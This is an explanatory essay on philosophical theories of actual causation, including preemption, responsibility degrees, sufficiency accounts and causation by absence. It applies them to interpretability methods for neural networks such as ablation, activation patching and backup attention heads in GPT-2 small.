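Gong and colleagues' model of a perfect backup, where the signal is $q + (1-q)b$, defeats both single ablations and gradual changes. To apply Halpern's definition, we give the backup's contribution a variable of its own:

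$$r = (1 - q)\,b, \qquad \text{signal} = q + r.$$

In the intact model, $r$ is 0. If we hold $r$ at 0 and ablate the primary, the signal falls to 0, so the primary is a cause. Ablating the backup never lowers the signal, whatever we hold fixed. But if the model contains only $q$, $b$ and the signal, we have no variable to hold fixed that would distinguish the primary from the backup, and the definition counts the two as a joint cause.

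With activation patching, we store the backup's activation from the intact run, ablate the primary in a second run, and overwrite the backup with its stored activation. Gong and colleagues did this when they froze groups of heads in GPT-2 small. A head's direct effect is the extreme case, the effect of removing the head while every later component keeps its activation from the intact run. Patching a single connection is more selective, because one later component receives the altered signal while everything else that reads from the same head still gets the original.

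None of these methods determines which components a researcher may freeze. Halpern's definition requires only that *some* set W works, and in a network this can give the wrong answer. The problem appears when we compare a head that has a backup with a head that triggers its own cancellation, as in the anti-erasure that Rushing and Nanda found. Suppose the model answers "Mary" when the total is positive.

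| | Head with a backup | Head that provokes its own cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of everything else | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution of the head | 1 | 1 |
| Later component, head intact | 0 | −1 |
| Later component, head ablated | 1 | 0 |
| Total, intact | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total, head ablated | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total, head ablated and later component frozen | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All three totals match, so both heads are causes of "Mary" under Halpern's definition. That is right for the head with a backup. But the other head only offsets a suppression that would not have occurred without it, so crediting it with the answer is odd. Halpern discusses a similarly structured story, in which an assassin poisons a drink only because a bodyguard has already put in the antidote. Under all versions of the definition, the antidote caused the victim to survive.

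*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) notes that a story of this kind has the same equations as simple preemption once the variables are relabeled. It therefore distinguishes the two by how normal the imagined situation is, which matters even more for omissions. In a network, we can at least look at the later component's intact contribution. Freezing a contribution near zero prevents a backup from taking over, while freezing a strongly negative one preserves a suppression that the earlier head caused. Much of the apparent repair in GPT-2 small may come from negative heads, so a researcher who freezes every later head mixes these two cases.

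We also need to restrict the alternative value $c'$. Halpern's examples mostly use variables with two or three values, but an attention head's output is a long list of numbers. If we allow every possible output vector, nearly every head that writes to the last position becomes a cause of "Mary", even with nothing frozen, because some vector would be extreme enough to make the model predict "John". The definition is informative only if we limit the alternatives, for example to the head's activations on a chosen set of corrupted prompts.

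### Each cause or part of a cause

When lightning and a dropped match are each enough to start a forest fire, each is a cause under the 2005 definition. To show this for the lightning, we suppose that nobody dropped the match. The 2015 definition doesn't allow that supposition, because somebody did drop it, so only the lightning and the match together are a cause. Halpern calls each of them *part* of a cause and notes that what we call a cause in everyday speech is often part of a cause in this sense.

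Under the 2005 definition, each of two redundant heads is thus a cause, as Schaffer holds. The 2015 definition is closer to the view that only the pair is a cause. Its practical advantage is that it distinguishes cases where both heads are needed from cases where either is enough. Each head is a cause by itself in the first case and only part of a cause in the second, whereas the 2005 definition counts each head as a cause in both.

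The 2005 definition can also count too many things as causes. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. If we add a third candidate for whom nobody votes, the definition makes B's two supporters causes of A's victory, because if eight of A's voters had switched to the third candidate, B's supporters could have made A lose by switching too. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the same reasoning could make a head that pushes toward "John" a cause of "Mary". The 2015 definition does not count the losing voters as causes.

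Adding variables to a causal model can turn part of a cause into a cause by itself. Suppose that heads A and B feed three neurons, one that is active when only A is on, one when only B is on, and one when both are on, and that any of the three produces "Mary". With both heads on, only the third neuron is active. If we hold the other two at 0 and ablate A, no neuron is active and the answer changes, so A is now a cause by itself. Halpern considers this a feature, since including the neurons indicates that we care how the answer came about. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) defends adding variables to distinguish stories that otherwise look the same. In a network, though, the neurons are there whether or not the researcher includes them in the causal model. Two researchers could study the same heads and correctly reach different verdicts because only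 one of them included the neurons.

### Preemption without evidence

Suppose one company dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60 kg, and 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. On the 2015 definition, only the first company caused the deaths. The second isn't part of a cause, because removing the first company's waste would have been enough to save the fish.

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects to verdicts of this kind. In his example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. The 2015 definition treats Jane as preempted and so excludes her as a cause, although nothing in the story blocked her poison. The definition would include her if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, even though Jane's own action would be the same. Dyrkolbotn proposes that a candidate should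 count as a cause if it would make a difference once we remove other causes, unless some variable that is not itself a cause shows that something blocked it. Jane counts as a cause under this test, but Billy does not, because his stone did not hit the bottle.

The objection matters for neural networks because their components often add unequal amounts to a sum. Suppose "Mary" wins if the contributions of two heads reach 0.8, and that head A adds 1 and head B adds 0.6. Halpern's definition makes A the only cause. If we instead describe A as two components that add 0.5 each, B becomes part of a joint cause, even though the network is the same. This is because removing B together with either half of A leaves only 0.5, while no single removal brings the sum below 0.8.

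Halpern had considered the pollution case in 2015. He thought the right answer was unclear and suggested measuring blame instead, which can give the smaller polluter a share even when it is not a cause. A defender could add that if the doses interact, the model should include a variable that shows how. Both replies are reasonable, but anyone who gives either one concedes that the definition alone can exclude a contributor without evidence that anything blocked it.

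Dyrkolbotn also objects that the definition gets the right answer about the stones by using a situation that its own equations rule out, in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. He would rather treat Billy's failure to hit the bottle as direct evidence that Billy did not contribute. Freezing a backup raises the same worry, because the backup keeps its activation from the intact model in a run where it would normally have responded. There may be no prompt that produces this combination.

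Researchers can often supply the evidence that Dyrkolbotn asks for, because they can read every activation. For example, the backup head L10H2 contributes very little in the intact model, which is evidence that it was blocked. L10H10 shows no sign of having been blocked, so it should count as a contributor even if the answer never depends on it.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number. A cause's degree of responsibility is

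$$\frac{1}{k + 1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables whose values we must *change* before the effect depends on the cause. Something that isn't a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has degree 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others must switch before any one vote matters, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

With two redundant heads, we have to ablate one before the answer depends on the other, so each has degree 1/2. With ten, we have to ablate nine, so each has degree 1/10. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure fault tolerance. In their example, a degree of 1/3 means that the system survives any two failures. A low degree doesn't mean that a head does little, because adding a redundant copy of a head lowers its degree without changing what the head does.

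Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the whole effect among the components. Imagine ablating all $n$ components one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average drop in the output when its turn comes:

$$\phi_M = \sum_{C \not\ni M} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[\,Y(C) - Y(C \cup \{M\})\,\big],$$

where $Y(C)$ is the output when we have ablated the components in C. In the table, every component is on, and the output falls from 1 to 0 when we ablate them all.

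| Arrangement | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads, either enough | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Ten heads, any one enough | 1/10 each | 1/10 each |
| Two heads, both needed | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| A alone enough, or B and C together | 1/2 each | A 2/3, B and C 1/6 each |
| Primary with a perfect backup | primary 1, backup 0 | 1/2 each |

The two measures agree on simple redundancy and disagree elsewhere. Unlike Shapley values, degree of responsibility distinguishes heads that are both needed from heads that are each enough alone. But *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticizes the degree for using only the smallest set that a component belongs to. In the fourth row, removing A with either B or C changes the answer, and the paper argues that a measure should reflect A's membership in both pairs.

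Shapley values handle backups badly because they use only final outputs, which are the same whichever component produced them. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lending. A bank rejects all women and checks only men's credit scores. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values to explain predictions, splits the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit. On Halpern's definition, her gender is the cause, because the bank would have lent her the money if she had been a man and had still not failed a credit check. Her bad credit was only a backup, since the bank never checked it.

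The degree of 1 for a primary with a perfect backup depends on a convention. Chockler and Halpern count only the variables we change, so holding the backup at its actual value doesn't add to the count. They note that one might disallow the unrealistic combination of a disabled primary and a backup that stays at its actual value. We would then have to switch the backup off as well, and the primary's degree would be 1/2. The same choice gives Suzy a degree of 1 or 1/2, so a researcher who reports these numbers should say whether variables could be held at their actual values without being counted.

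Degrees of responsibility also help distinguish a component's role in one answer from its general role. In the earlier example, head A has an average ablation effect of only 0.1 because a second head is also enough on nine prompts in ten. Its average degree of responsibility is $0.9 \times \tfrac12 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.55$. A head that is active only on the one prompt in ten that it decides has the same average ablation effect, but its average degree of responsibility is 0.1. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also averages responsibility, over the situations that an agent considers possible.

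### Accounts that start from sufficiency

An older tradition defines a cause by whether it was enough for its effect, rather than by whether the effect would have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021), theories that define causes by regularities were used less and less after Lewis criticized them in 1973. But they handle overdetermination easily. The philosopher John Mackie held that a cause is typically an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. Under a similar test from the legal scholar Richard Wright, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. When two stones strike at once, each passes this test because each belongs to a set that was sufficient without the other stone.

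Preemption looks harder, because Billy's accurate throw guaranteed that the bottle would break, either by his stone or by Suzy's, and so seems to be sufficient too. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) explains Wright's reply, which is that the effect must follow through a series of causal laws whose conditions were all actually met, so logical sufficiency is not enough. Suzy's throw meets this requirement because it led to a hit that broke the bottle, while Billy's throw never led to a hit. Strevens (2007) argues that Mackie's account also gives a fully satisfactory treatment of the standard preemption cases, without the complicated amendments that counterfactual theories need.

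Wright distrusted structural equations, but Beckers shows that they can express his test, because each equation can serve as a set of causal laws. The resulting definition traces which conditions were enough at each step, and Beckers adds a weak requirement that the cause make a difference. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, also gives a definition modeled on Wright's test and proves that it is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition under conditions that hold in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples.

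*A Ramsey Test Analysis of Causation for Causal Models* (Andreas and Günther, 2021) takes an inferential approach based on Frank Ramsey's test for "if A, then B", which is to suppose A and see whether B follows from it and your other beliefs. The paper's strengthened version first sets aside what we know about A and B. When two heads are each enough to make the model answer "Mary", and we set aside both activations and the answer, we can't tell what the model will say. If we then learn that the first head is on, "Mary" follows whatever the second is doing, so the first head is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second. Denoising is a weaker test of the same kind, because it checks only one value of the other head.

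Andreas and Günther (2022) present this removal of information as an alternative to testing dependence in imagined situations, one that avoids having to decide which components we may freeze. But simple inference is not enough for preemption, because we can also infer from Billy's throw that the bottle breaks. In another paper, they therefore combine production with a weak difference-making condition. They argue that the result handles overdetermination, preemption and switches, such as a railway switch that only changes which track a train takes to the same station.

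In the sufficiency tradition, we would test whether a head caused a behavior by following its output forward, instead of removing the head and freezing its backups. At each step, we would check that the output reached the next component and was enough, together with the other conditions actually present, to produce that component's activity. But when a component's activity is a matter of degree, we still need a threshold for "enough", and one is hard to set in a model that mostly adds up small contributions.

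### Computing actual causes of a prediction

We have to search over both C and W to find every cause under Halpern's definition. Each variable can belong to C, be frozen in W, or follow its equation, which gives up to $3^n$ combinations for $n$ variables. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, August 2026) presents an algorithm that finds all the minimal causes of a network's prediction. The algorithm's variables are yes-or-no features of the input. A set of equations describes how the features affect each other, and the network converts the features into a score.

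In their example, a bank's network gives an applicant a default risk of 0.66, above the cutoff of 0.5. Changing "high expenses" to "no" lowers the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Changing "negative cashflow" to "no" doesn't bring the risk below the cutoff, because in this applicant's equations it also switches "unsecured exposure" to "yes". If exposure is held at "no", the same change does bring the risk below the cutoff, so negative cashflow is also a cause, though an ordinary test of dependence would have missed it.

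The algorithm avoids trying every combination by treating many of them at once:

1. Take the candidate causes in order of size, and skip any that contains a cause already found.
2. Set the candidate's features to their opposite values, and leave open which of the others to freeze.
3. Calculate a range that must contain the network's score for every way of freezing them.
4. If the whole range leaves the prediction unchanged, discard all those combinations. If the whole range changes it, the candidate is a cause.
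5. Otherwise pick one undecided feature, split the problem into a version where it is frozen and one where it is free, and repeat.

On synthetic problems with a 180-second limit, the algorithm completed every run with up to 28 features, where there are about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ combinations and the median time was 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs timed out at 30 features, and all of them did at 34. Exhaustive search could handle up to 20 features, where it took a median of 92 seconds, compared with 5.8 for the algorithm. Varying the network's size from 96 to 8,160 hidden units made little difference. In 68.7% of the completed runs there was more than one minimal cause, so an explanation that reports only one will often leave out others.

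Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that selects households in a US food-assistance program for error reviews. The median household had 23 minimal causes, which is a long list for anyone who wants to know why the network selected that household. When the researchers ignored the dependencies between features, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under their equations.

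The method assumes that someone has supplied correct equations for the features, which is a strong assumption when the features describe households or loan applicants. The equations for a network's components are known exactly, but the algorithm doesn't cover them. Because activations are continuous, someone would first have to specify which interventions are allowed and what makes a cause minimal, as Strobel and colleagues say of continuous models generally. There are also many more combinations, about $5 \times 10^{68}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The 26 heads of the published name circuit give only $2.5 \times 10^{12}$, but calculating useful ranges through several transformer layers would be a separate problem.

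Urbaniak and colleagues draw frozen sets at random and average the results, rather than searching for one set that reveals a dependence. They prove that, under certain conditions, the exact average is positive if and only if the candidate is an actual cause. A limited sample may still miss a dependence that only a few frozen sets reveal. This could easily happen in GPT-2 small, where freezing a few backups is usually not enough to change the answer.

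## Whether an absence can be a cause

An omission is something that does not happen, or is not there, offered as a cause. A structural equation can represent "the gardener waters the plants" as a variable that is either 1 or 0, and a definition like Halpern's can count either value as a cause. If the value is 0 and the plants die, the gardener's omission can count as a cause of their death. Some philosophers accept that omissions are causes just as events are. Others object that the absence of an event is nothing at all, so it cannot cause anything.

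### Causes that remove an obstacle

As the gardener's case shows, omissions pass the same test that events do. Lewis defended the view that omissions can be causes with a more dramatic example in "Void and Object". A person cast into a void would soon die, although a void contains nothing that could act on anyone. Beebee (2004), who disagrees with Lewis in *Causing and Nothingness*, quotes his argument that anyone who denies that absences cause anything must also deny that the void is deadly. Lewis thought that stating this view was enough to refute it.

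Absences also seem to be links in ordinary causal chains. Schaffer, in *Causation by Disconnection* (2000), gives the example of a gun. In a cocked revolver, a coiled spring pushes the hammer toward the bullet, and a catch called the sear holds it back. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way. The spring supplies all the force that drives the hammer, so the trigger makes the gun fire only by way of an absence, namely that the sear no longer blocks the hammer. If absences can't be links in a causal chain, then pulling the trigger doesn't cause the gun to fire.

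This is double prevention, where C stops something that would have stopped E. Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, reports Schaffer's conclusion that such mechanisms are very common, so anyone who rejects absences as causes must reject a vast number of respectable causal claims. Fazekas and Kampis, in *Turning Negative Causation Back to Positive*, reply that philosophers gave up too quickly on the idea that causes connect physically to their effects.

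Lewis also found absences hard to accommodate. In *Causation As Influence*, he asks what the many mechanisms of causation have in common, and finds the question especially hard to answer when absences are among the causes, the effects and the steps between them.

### Absences that explain without causing

In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe defends a theory on which causation is a physical process. A causal process is the path of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as momentum. Two processes interact when they cross and exchange some of that quantity. A rock thrown at a window passes some of its momentum to the glass. If nobody throws a rock, no process connects anyone to the window, so on this theory not throwing one does not cause the window to stay intact.

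Dowe calls the relation between an omission and its apparent effect quasi-causation. An omission quasi-causes an effect if

1. some actual process caused the effect, and
2. the omitted event would have prevented the effect by interacting with that process.

The plants died because they lost water. Watering them would have interfered with that process, so the gardener's omission quasi-caused their death. The omission is not part of the actual process and matters only to what would have happened otherwise. Dowe therefore describes quasi-causation as essentially the mere possibility of genuine causation.

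On this theory, holding someone's head under water does not, strictly speaking, cause their death, because it kills by keeping oxygen out. Dowe accepts this surprising result. He argues that we often don't know whether a process works by contact or by prevention, so our intuitions can't depend on the difference. The difference also doesn't matter in practice, because quasi-causes, like causes, can be means to an end, raise the chance of an outcome, serve as evidence and feature in explanations.

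Dowe also doubts that intuitions about single cases can settle the question. Most people would say that a person who holds someone under water caused the death, and would deny that they caused the death of some penguins by failing to fly to the Antarctic and stop a shark. But a theory has to treat the two cases alike, counting both as causes if it admits omissions and neither if it excludes them.

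Beebee also denies that absences are causes, but thinks we can cite them in explanations. Following Lewis, she holds that we explain an event by giving information about its causal history, and that this information need not name a cause. "JFK died because somebody shot him" is a true explanation, although no event consists of somebody-or-other's shooting him and only a particular person's shot could be the cause. Likewise, we learn from "the plants died because the gardener didn't water them" that the causal history of their death contains no watering, and that with a watering things would have gone differently. In the void, events inside the victim's body cause the death. When we explain the death by mentioning the void, we give the information that the forces that normally keep us alive were missing.

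In *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated*, Meadows (2024) argues that views like Beebee's lack adequate motivation. These views offer an alternative account of what we are doing when we cite absences as causes. Meadows considers a range of arguments for adopting that account and rejects them.

This dispute would hardly change how a researcher tests a model. Lewis, Dowe and Beebee would all agree that GPT-2 small would have favored "John" on some prompts if the text had contained a second "Mary". They would disagree about whether its absence *caused* the answer "Mary", or only quasi-caused or explained it.

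### Dependence and production

In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Hall argues that both sides are right, because "cause" has two meanings. In his main example, Suzy flies a plane to bomb a target. An enemy pilot would have shot her down, but Billy shoots the enemy down first, far away and without her knowledge. The bombing depends on Billy's shot. When Hall informally polled people, they disagreed about whether the shot caused the bombing. He argues that counting it as a cause conflicts with three principles that most of us take for granted.

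- **Locality:** a continuous chain of causes connects every cause to its effect. Nothing travels from Billy's shot to Suzy's plane or to the target.
- **Intrinsicness:** the events in a process, together with the laws of nature, settle what caused what within it. Suppose the enemy's base had been about to call the pilot home. Then Billy's shot would have made no difference to the bombing, although Billy, Suzy and the enemy pilot would all have done exactly the same things.
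- **Transitivity:** a cause of a cause is a cause. The enemy pilot's alarm clock went off that morning, and otherwise the pilot would not have been there for Billy to shoot. By this principle, the alarm clock helped to cause the bombing.

The same principles conflict with the claim that omissions are causes. But they fit the case of Suzy's stone and the bottle, where a continuous process led from her throw to the breaking and would have been much the same without Billy. Hall therefore distinguishes *production*, which satisfies the three principles, from *dependence*, which does not. Omissions can be causes only in the sense of dependence.

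| Candidate cause | Effect depends on it | It produces the effect |
|---|---|---|
| A stone that breaks a bottle, with no backup | yes | yes |
| Suzy's stone, with Billy's just behind it | no | yes |
| Billy's shooting down the enemy pilot | yes | no |
| The gardener's not watering the plants | yes | no |

Hall's tentative analysis of production starts from sets of events that are enough for an effect, meaning that the effect follows from the laws of nature, the occurrence of those events and the assumption that nothing else happens at the time. These sets contain only genuine events, so an omission can't produce anything. Hall is more confident of the distinction than of this analysis, and presents the grouping of the principles as a working hypothesis.

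A small network can have the same structure as the story about the planes. Let T be a threat to the answer, B a unit that passes the threat on, A a unit that inhibits B, and Y the answer:

$$B = \max(0,\, T - A), \qquad Y = \max(0,\, 1 - B).$$

| T | A | B | Y | Y with A set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A, B and Y have the same activations in both rows, but the answer depends on A only in the first row. The difference comes from T, which is not on the path from A to Y, just as the enemy's base is not on the path from Billy's shot to the bombing. So we can't tell whether A mattered from the activations along the path from A to Y.

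In double prevention, ablating A reveals that Y depends on it. Ablation misses causes that have backups, but here A has none. To find out how Y depends on A, we can ablate A again while freezing B at 0. Y then stays at 1, so A affects the answer only by keeping B inactive.

### Too many absences

If dependence is enough for causation, then nearly everything that failed to happen is a cause of something, and the Queen's not watering the plants is one example. Hall notes that the causes of typing a paper would include the failure of a meteorite to strike the house and the failure of the President to walk in and interrupt. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* gives a hospital example. A doctor forgets to give Billy his medication, and 99 other doctors, who are not responsible for Billy, don't give it to him either. Billy's illness depends equally on each of the 100 omissions.

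One answer is that we single out omissions that violate a norm. Beebee, drawing on legal writers, shows that these norms vary. If Flora usually waters her neighbor's orchids and then stops, her omission stands out because it is unusual. A dog owner who ignores the dog's eye disease violates a moral duty, even if neglecting the dog is usual for that owner. Whether a drug company's failure to warn of a side effect counts as a cause seems to depend on whether the company could have foreseen the side effect.

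The philosopher Sarah McGrath turned this idea into a definition in 2005. As Vaassen summarizes it, an absence causes an effect if the effect depends on the absence and the missing event would have been a *normal preventer* of the effect. A gardener's watering is a normal preventer of the plants' death, but the Queen's is not. Norms of proper functioning count too, so an alarm clock that fails to go off can make someone late. Vaassen cites experiments indicating that norms affect which absences people call causes.

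Beebee agrees that norms explain how we talk, but denies that they determine what causes what. If they did, and you and I disagreed about what a drug company should have foreseen, the same omission could be a cause by your standards but not by mine. Even a purely statistical norm can be unclear. Suppose Flora, who has been watering the orchids as a favor, always does such favors for about a month and then stops. Her failure to water them on day 31 is abnormal compared with the past month, but normal for Flora.

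We might replace norms with possibility, and count an omission as a cause only if the missing event could easily have happened. Flora could have watered the orchids much more easily than someone on the other side of the world could. Beebee replies that we would need a cutoff for "easily", that any cutoff would be arbitrary, and that the right one might vary from case to case. In her view, the orchids died because Flora didn't water them, and it is also true that they died because you didn't, though the second explanation is useless to most people who ask.

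Vaassen raises a different objection, which matters more for neural networks. When someone pulls a revolver's trigger, the sear is supposed to stop blocking the hammer. This absence is normal, but it is an essential step in firing the gun, so abnormal absences can't be the only ones that are causes. McGrath's definition can handle a revolver cocked by hand, because the shooter might cock it and then not pull the trigger, in which case the sear would prevent the firing in the normal way. But in a double-action revolver, one pull of the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it. The sear could then prevent the firing only if the mechanism malfunctioned, so it is not a normal preventer, and McGrath's definition wrongly excludes its release as a cause. Vaassen allows that someone might repair the definition or accept this result as a drawback.

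A trained network is a mechanism in this sense. In the small network above, B may be inactive on nearly every input, so its inactivity is normal, but that inactivity is still a step by which A affects the answer. An explanation that included only unusual absences would omit this step.

Contrastive accounts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes, help with the worry that an omission is nothing at all. They let us say that the gardener's napping *rather than watering* caused the plants to die rather than live, and a nap is an event. But they do not reduce the number of causes, because the Queen was also doing something rather than watering the plants. We still have to decide which alternatives are worth considering.

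### An antidote that nobody needed

A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but nobody has poisoned the coffee, and the victim survives. Most people say the antidote did not cause the victim to survive. Philosophers call this kind of case bogus prevention, because the antidote prevents nothing. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Christopher Hitchcock introduced this version in 2007, based on an earlier example by Eric Hiddleston.

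Let A be 1 if the assassin does *not* poison the coffee, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. The victim dies only if there is poison and no antidote, so

$$VS = \max(A, B).$$

This is also the equation for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would start on its own. In both stories, the two variables on the right equal 1, so the actual values also match.

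| | Forest fire | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| First variable is 1 | lightning strikes | nobody adds poison |
| Second variable is 1 | someone drops a match | the bodyguard adds an antidote |
| Result | fire | survival |
| Outcome if both were 0 | no fire | death |
| Usual judgment | the match is a cause | the antidote is not a cause |

A definition that uses only these equations and values must treat the match and the antidote alike. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition counts each as a cause. Halpern's 2015 definition counts each as part of a cause, which is hardly more plausible for the antidote. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* concludes, there must be more to causality than the structural equations.

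The best-known proposal is to add defaults. *Graded Causation and Defaults*, by Halpern and Hitchcock, ranks possible situations by how normal they are. To show that something is a cause, we have to imagine a situation in which the effect does not happen. Halpern describes a version of the definition that allows only situations at least as normal as the actual one. The match is a cause because we can imagine a forest with no lightning and no dropped match, which is more normal than what happened. The antidote is not a cause because we would have to imagine that someone poisoned the coffee, which is less normal.

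The same rule applies to the hospital case. A situation in which Billy's own doctor remembers the medication is at least as normal as the actual one. If we assume that doctors usually treat only their own patients, a situation in which an unrelated doctor treats Billy is less normal than the actual one. So only the omission by his own doctor is a cause.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* also uses the rankings to explain why people disagree. Philosophers hold a range of views about whether a neighbor who doesn't water the flowers during a drought is a cause of the flowers' death. They can agree on all the equations and still rank the situations differently. Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open which rankings people do or should use, so their framework can represent a disagreement about an omission but can't resolve it.

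There is another way to exclude the antidote, which uses no norms. Halpern adds a variable for whether the antidote neutralized any poison:

$$PN = \min(1 - A,\, B), \qquad VS = \max(A, PN).$$

There was no poison to neutralize, so PN is 0. These equations match those for Suzy's and Billy's stones, with the lack of poison in Suzy's place and the antidote in Billy's. The antidote neutralized nothing, just as Billy's stone hit nothing, so the antidote is neither a cause nor part of one. But the lack of poison, itself an absence, now counts as a cause of the victim's survival. Anyone who finds that odd still needs to rank situations by how normal they are, with poison in the coffee ranked as less normal than no poison.

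So the two-variable equation is not enough to determine what caused the victim to survive, but more detailed equations can at least rule out the antidote. Researchers can nearly always describe a network in more detail. If a unit would cancel a wrong signal but the signal never comes, they can check how much the unit canceled without deciding what is normal for a language model.

Adding detail may not settle the question, however, because a verdict about attention heads can change once a researcher includes neurons as well. Halpern proves that the answer to whether one thing caused another can switch between yes and no infinitely often as we keep adding variables, even if the relations among the original ones stay the same. Under suitable assumptions about normality, the answer can switch from yes to no but never back.

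### What could a transformer transfer?

If causation is the transfer of a conserved quantity, as Dowe holds, we should be able to say what one part of a network transfers to another. Mueller raises this question and leaves it open for transformers. For LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) and state space models, which carry a state vector from one token to the next, Mueller suggests looking for the components that write to the state or erase from it.

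Nothing in the residual stream is conserved in the way that Dowe's theory requires, although the stream is the obvious candidate because we can follow what a head adds to it to the components that read it. A stone loses the momentum it gives to a window, but when an attention head copies a name to the last position in the text, the stream at the name's own position loses nothing, and any number of other heads can copy the same name. An LSTM's state is not conserved either, because the network can shrink part of it without passing the lost amount on to anything else.

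Even if we accepted the residual stream as a substitute, tracing what components write to it would miss double prevention. In the small network above, A inhibits B, so B sends nothing to Y. The trace from A ends at B, although the answer depends on A. A researcher who used only this method would find the components that promote an answer but miss those that keep other components from suppressing it.

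Mueller concludes that counterfactual theories remain the most usable in interpretability research. That seems right, although tracing a component's output still helps distinguish a cause from a dormant backup.

### Three kinds of absence in a network

Later layers use an inactive neuron's activation of 0 in their calculations just as they would use 0.7, so the neuron is a less natural example of an absence than it looks. Whether the 0 represents something missing depends on the rest of the network. Researchers who say that something is absent could mean any of the following.

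| What is absent | What makes it so | How to test whether the output depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| A concept in the input, such as a second "Mary" | the text | add the concept to the text |
| Activity in a feature | the model's own computation on that text | make the feature active |
| A component's contribution | the researcher, by ablation | compare with the run without ablation |

These can come apart. Suppose that $x$ is 1 when the input contains a concept and 0 when it does not, and that a neuron computes

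$$h = \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

In an encoded absence, a neuron is active when a concept is missing. Researchers have studied this mainly in image classifiers. If a researcher ablates the neuron by setting it to 0, later layers receive the same signal from it that they would if the concept were present.

When a neuron has a bias, a constant added to its weighted inputs, an activation of zero can represent neither the presence nor the absence of a concept. Suppose $h = \max(0,\, x + 0.5)$, where $x$ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The neuron's activation is 1.5 with the concept and 0.5 without it. Setting the activation to 0 puts the neuron in a state that no value of $x$ between 0 and 1 produces.

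We can even change what zero means without changing what the network does. Suppose a unit $u$ is either 0 or 1, and the output is $y = 2u - 1$. Replace the unit with $v = 1 - u$ and adjust the next layer's weight and bias so that

$$y = 1 - 2v.$$

Both networks give the same output on every input. When $u$ is 1, the output is 1, and setting $u$ to 0 changes it to −1. But $v$ is already 0 on that input, so setting $v$ to 0 changes nothing. Zero ablation therefore gives different results for the two networks, even though they differ only in how they encode the same fact.

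Mueller makes a related point in a footnote. Researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled, except for units whose default value is 0. The main example is the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a bias plus a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Nearly all the feature activations $f_i$ are 0 on any given input. An inactive feature adds nothing to the sum, so "absent" can reasonably mean 0 here, although the bias $b$ remains and may carry information.

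A default of 0 brings back the problem of too many absences. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,000 features and 60 of them are active on a prompt. For many of the other 15,940, a high enough activation would have changed the model's answer, so under the dependence test, the inactivity of each of them caused the answer. Counting only active features as causes, because inactivity is normal, would repeat the mistake of excluding the revolver's sear, since a feature's inactivity may be what allows the model to give an answer.

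Activation patching narrows the list of absences that count as causes without appealing to norms. Suppose that a feature for French text is inactive when GPT-2 small completes an English sentence with "Mary", and that activating it would change the answer. If the corrupted prompt is also in English, the feature is inactive in both runs, so patching it has no effect and its inactivity is not listed as a cause. If the corrupted prompt is in French, patching activates the feature and changes the answer, which shows that the answer depends on the feature being inactive.

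## Image classifiers that use what is missing

Most methods for explaining an image classifier highlight parts of the image. If the classifier labels a photo "Irish setter", they may highlight the dog's snout and feet. But the score may also be high because the photo doesn't show another breed's snout, and that absence has no location in the photo to highlight.

### Pertinent negatives

Doctors routinely use absences in diagnosis. Cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but a patient who has them without sputum or chills most likely has flu. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) calls the missing sputum and chills pertinent negatives and applies the idea to neural networks. For a classifier, a pertinent negative is a minimal set of features missing from the input that would change the classification if added. In one handwritten 3, adding a short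 horizontal line at the top changes the classification to 5, so the line's absence is part of the explanation for "3".

The method searches for an addition $\delta$ to the image $x$ that minimizes

$$c\,\max\{s_t(x+\delta) - \max_{i \ne t} s_i(x+\delta),\, -\kappa\} + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\|x + \delta - AE(x+\delta)\|_2^2.$$

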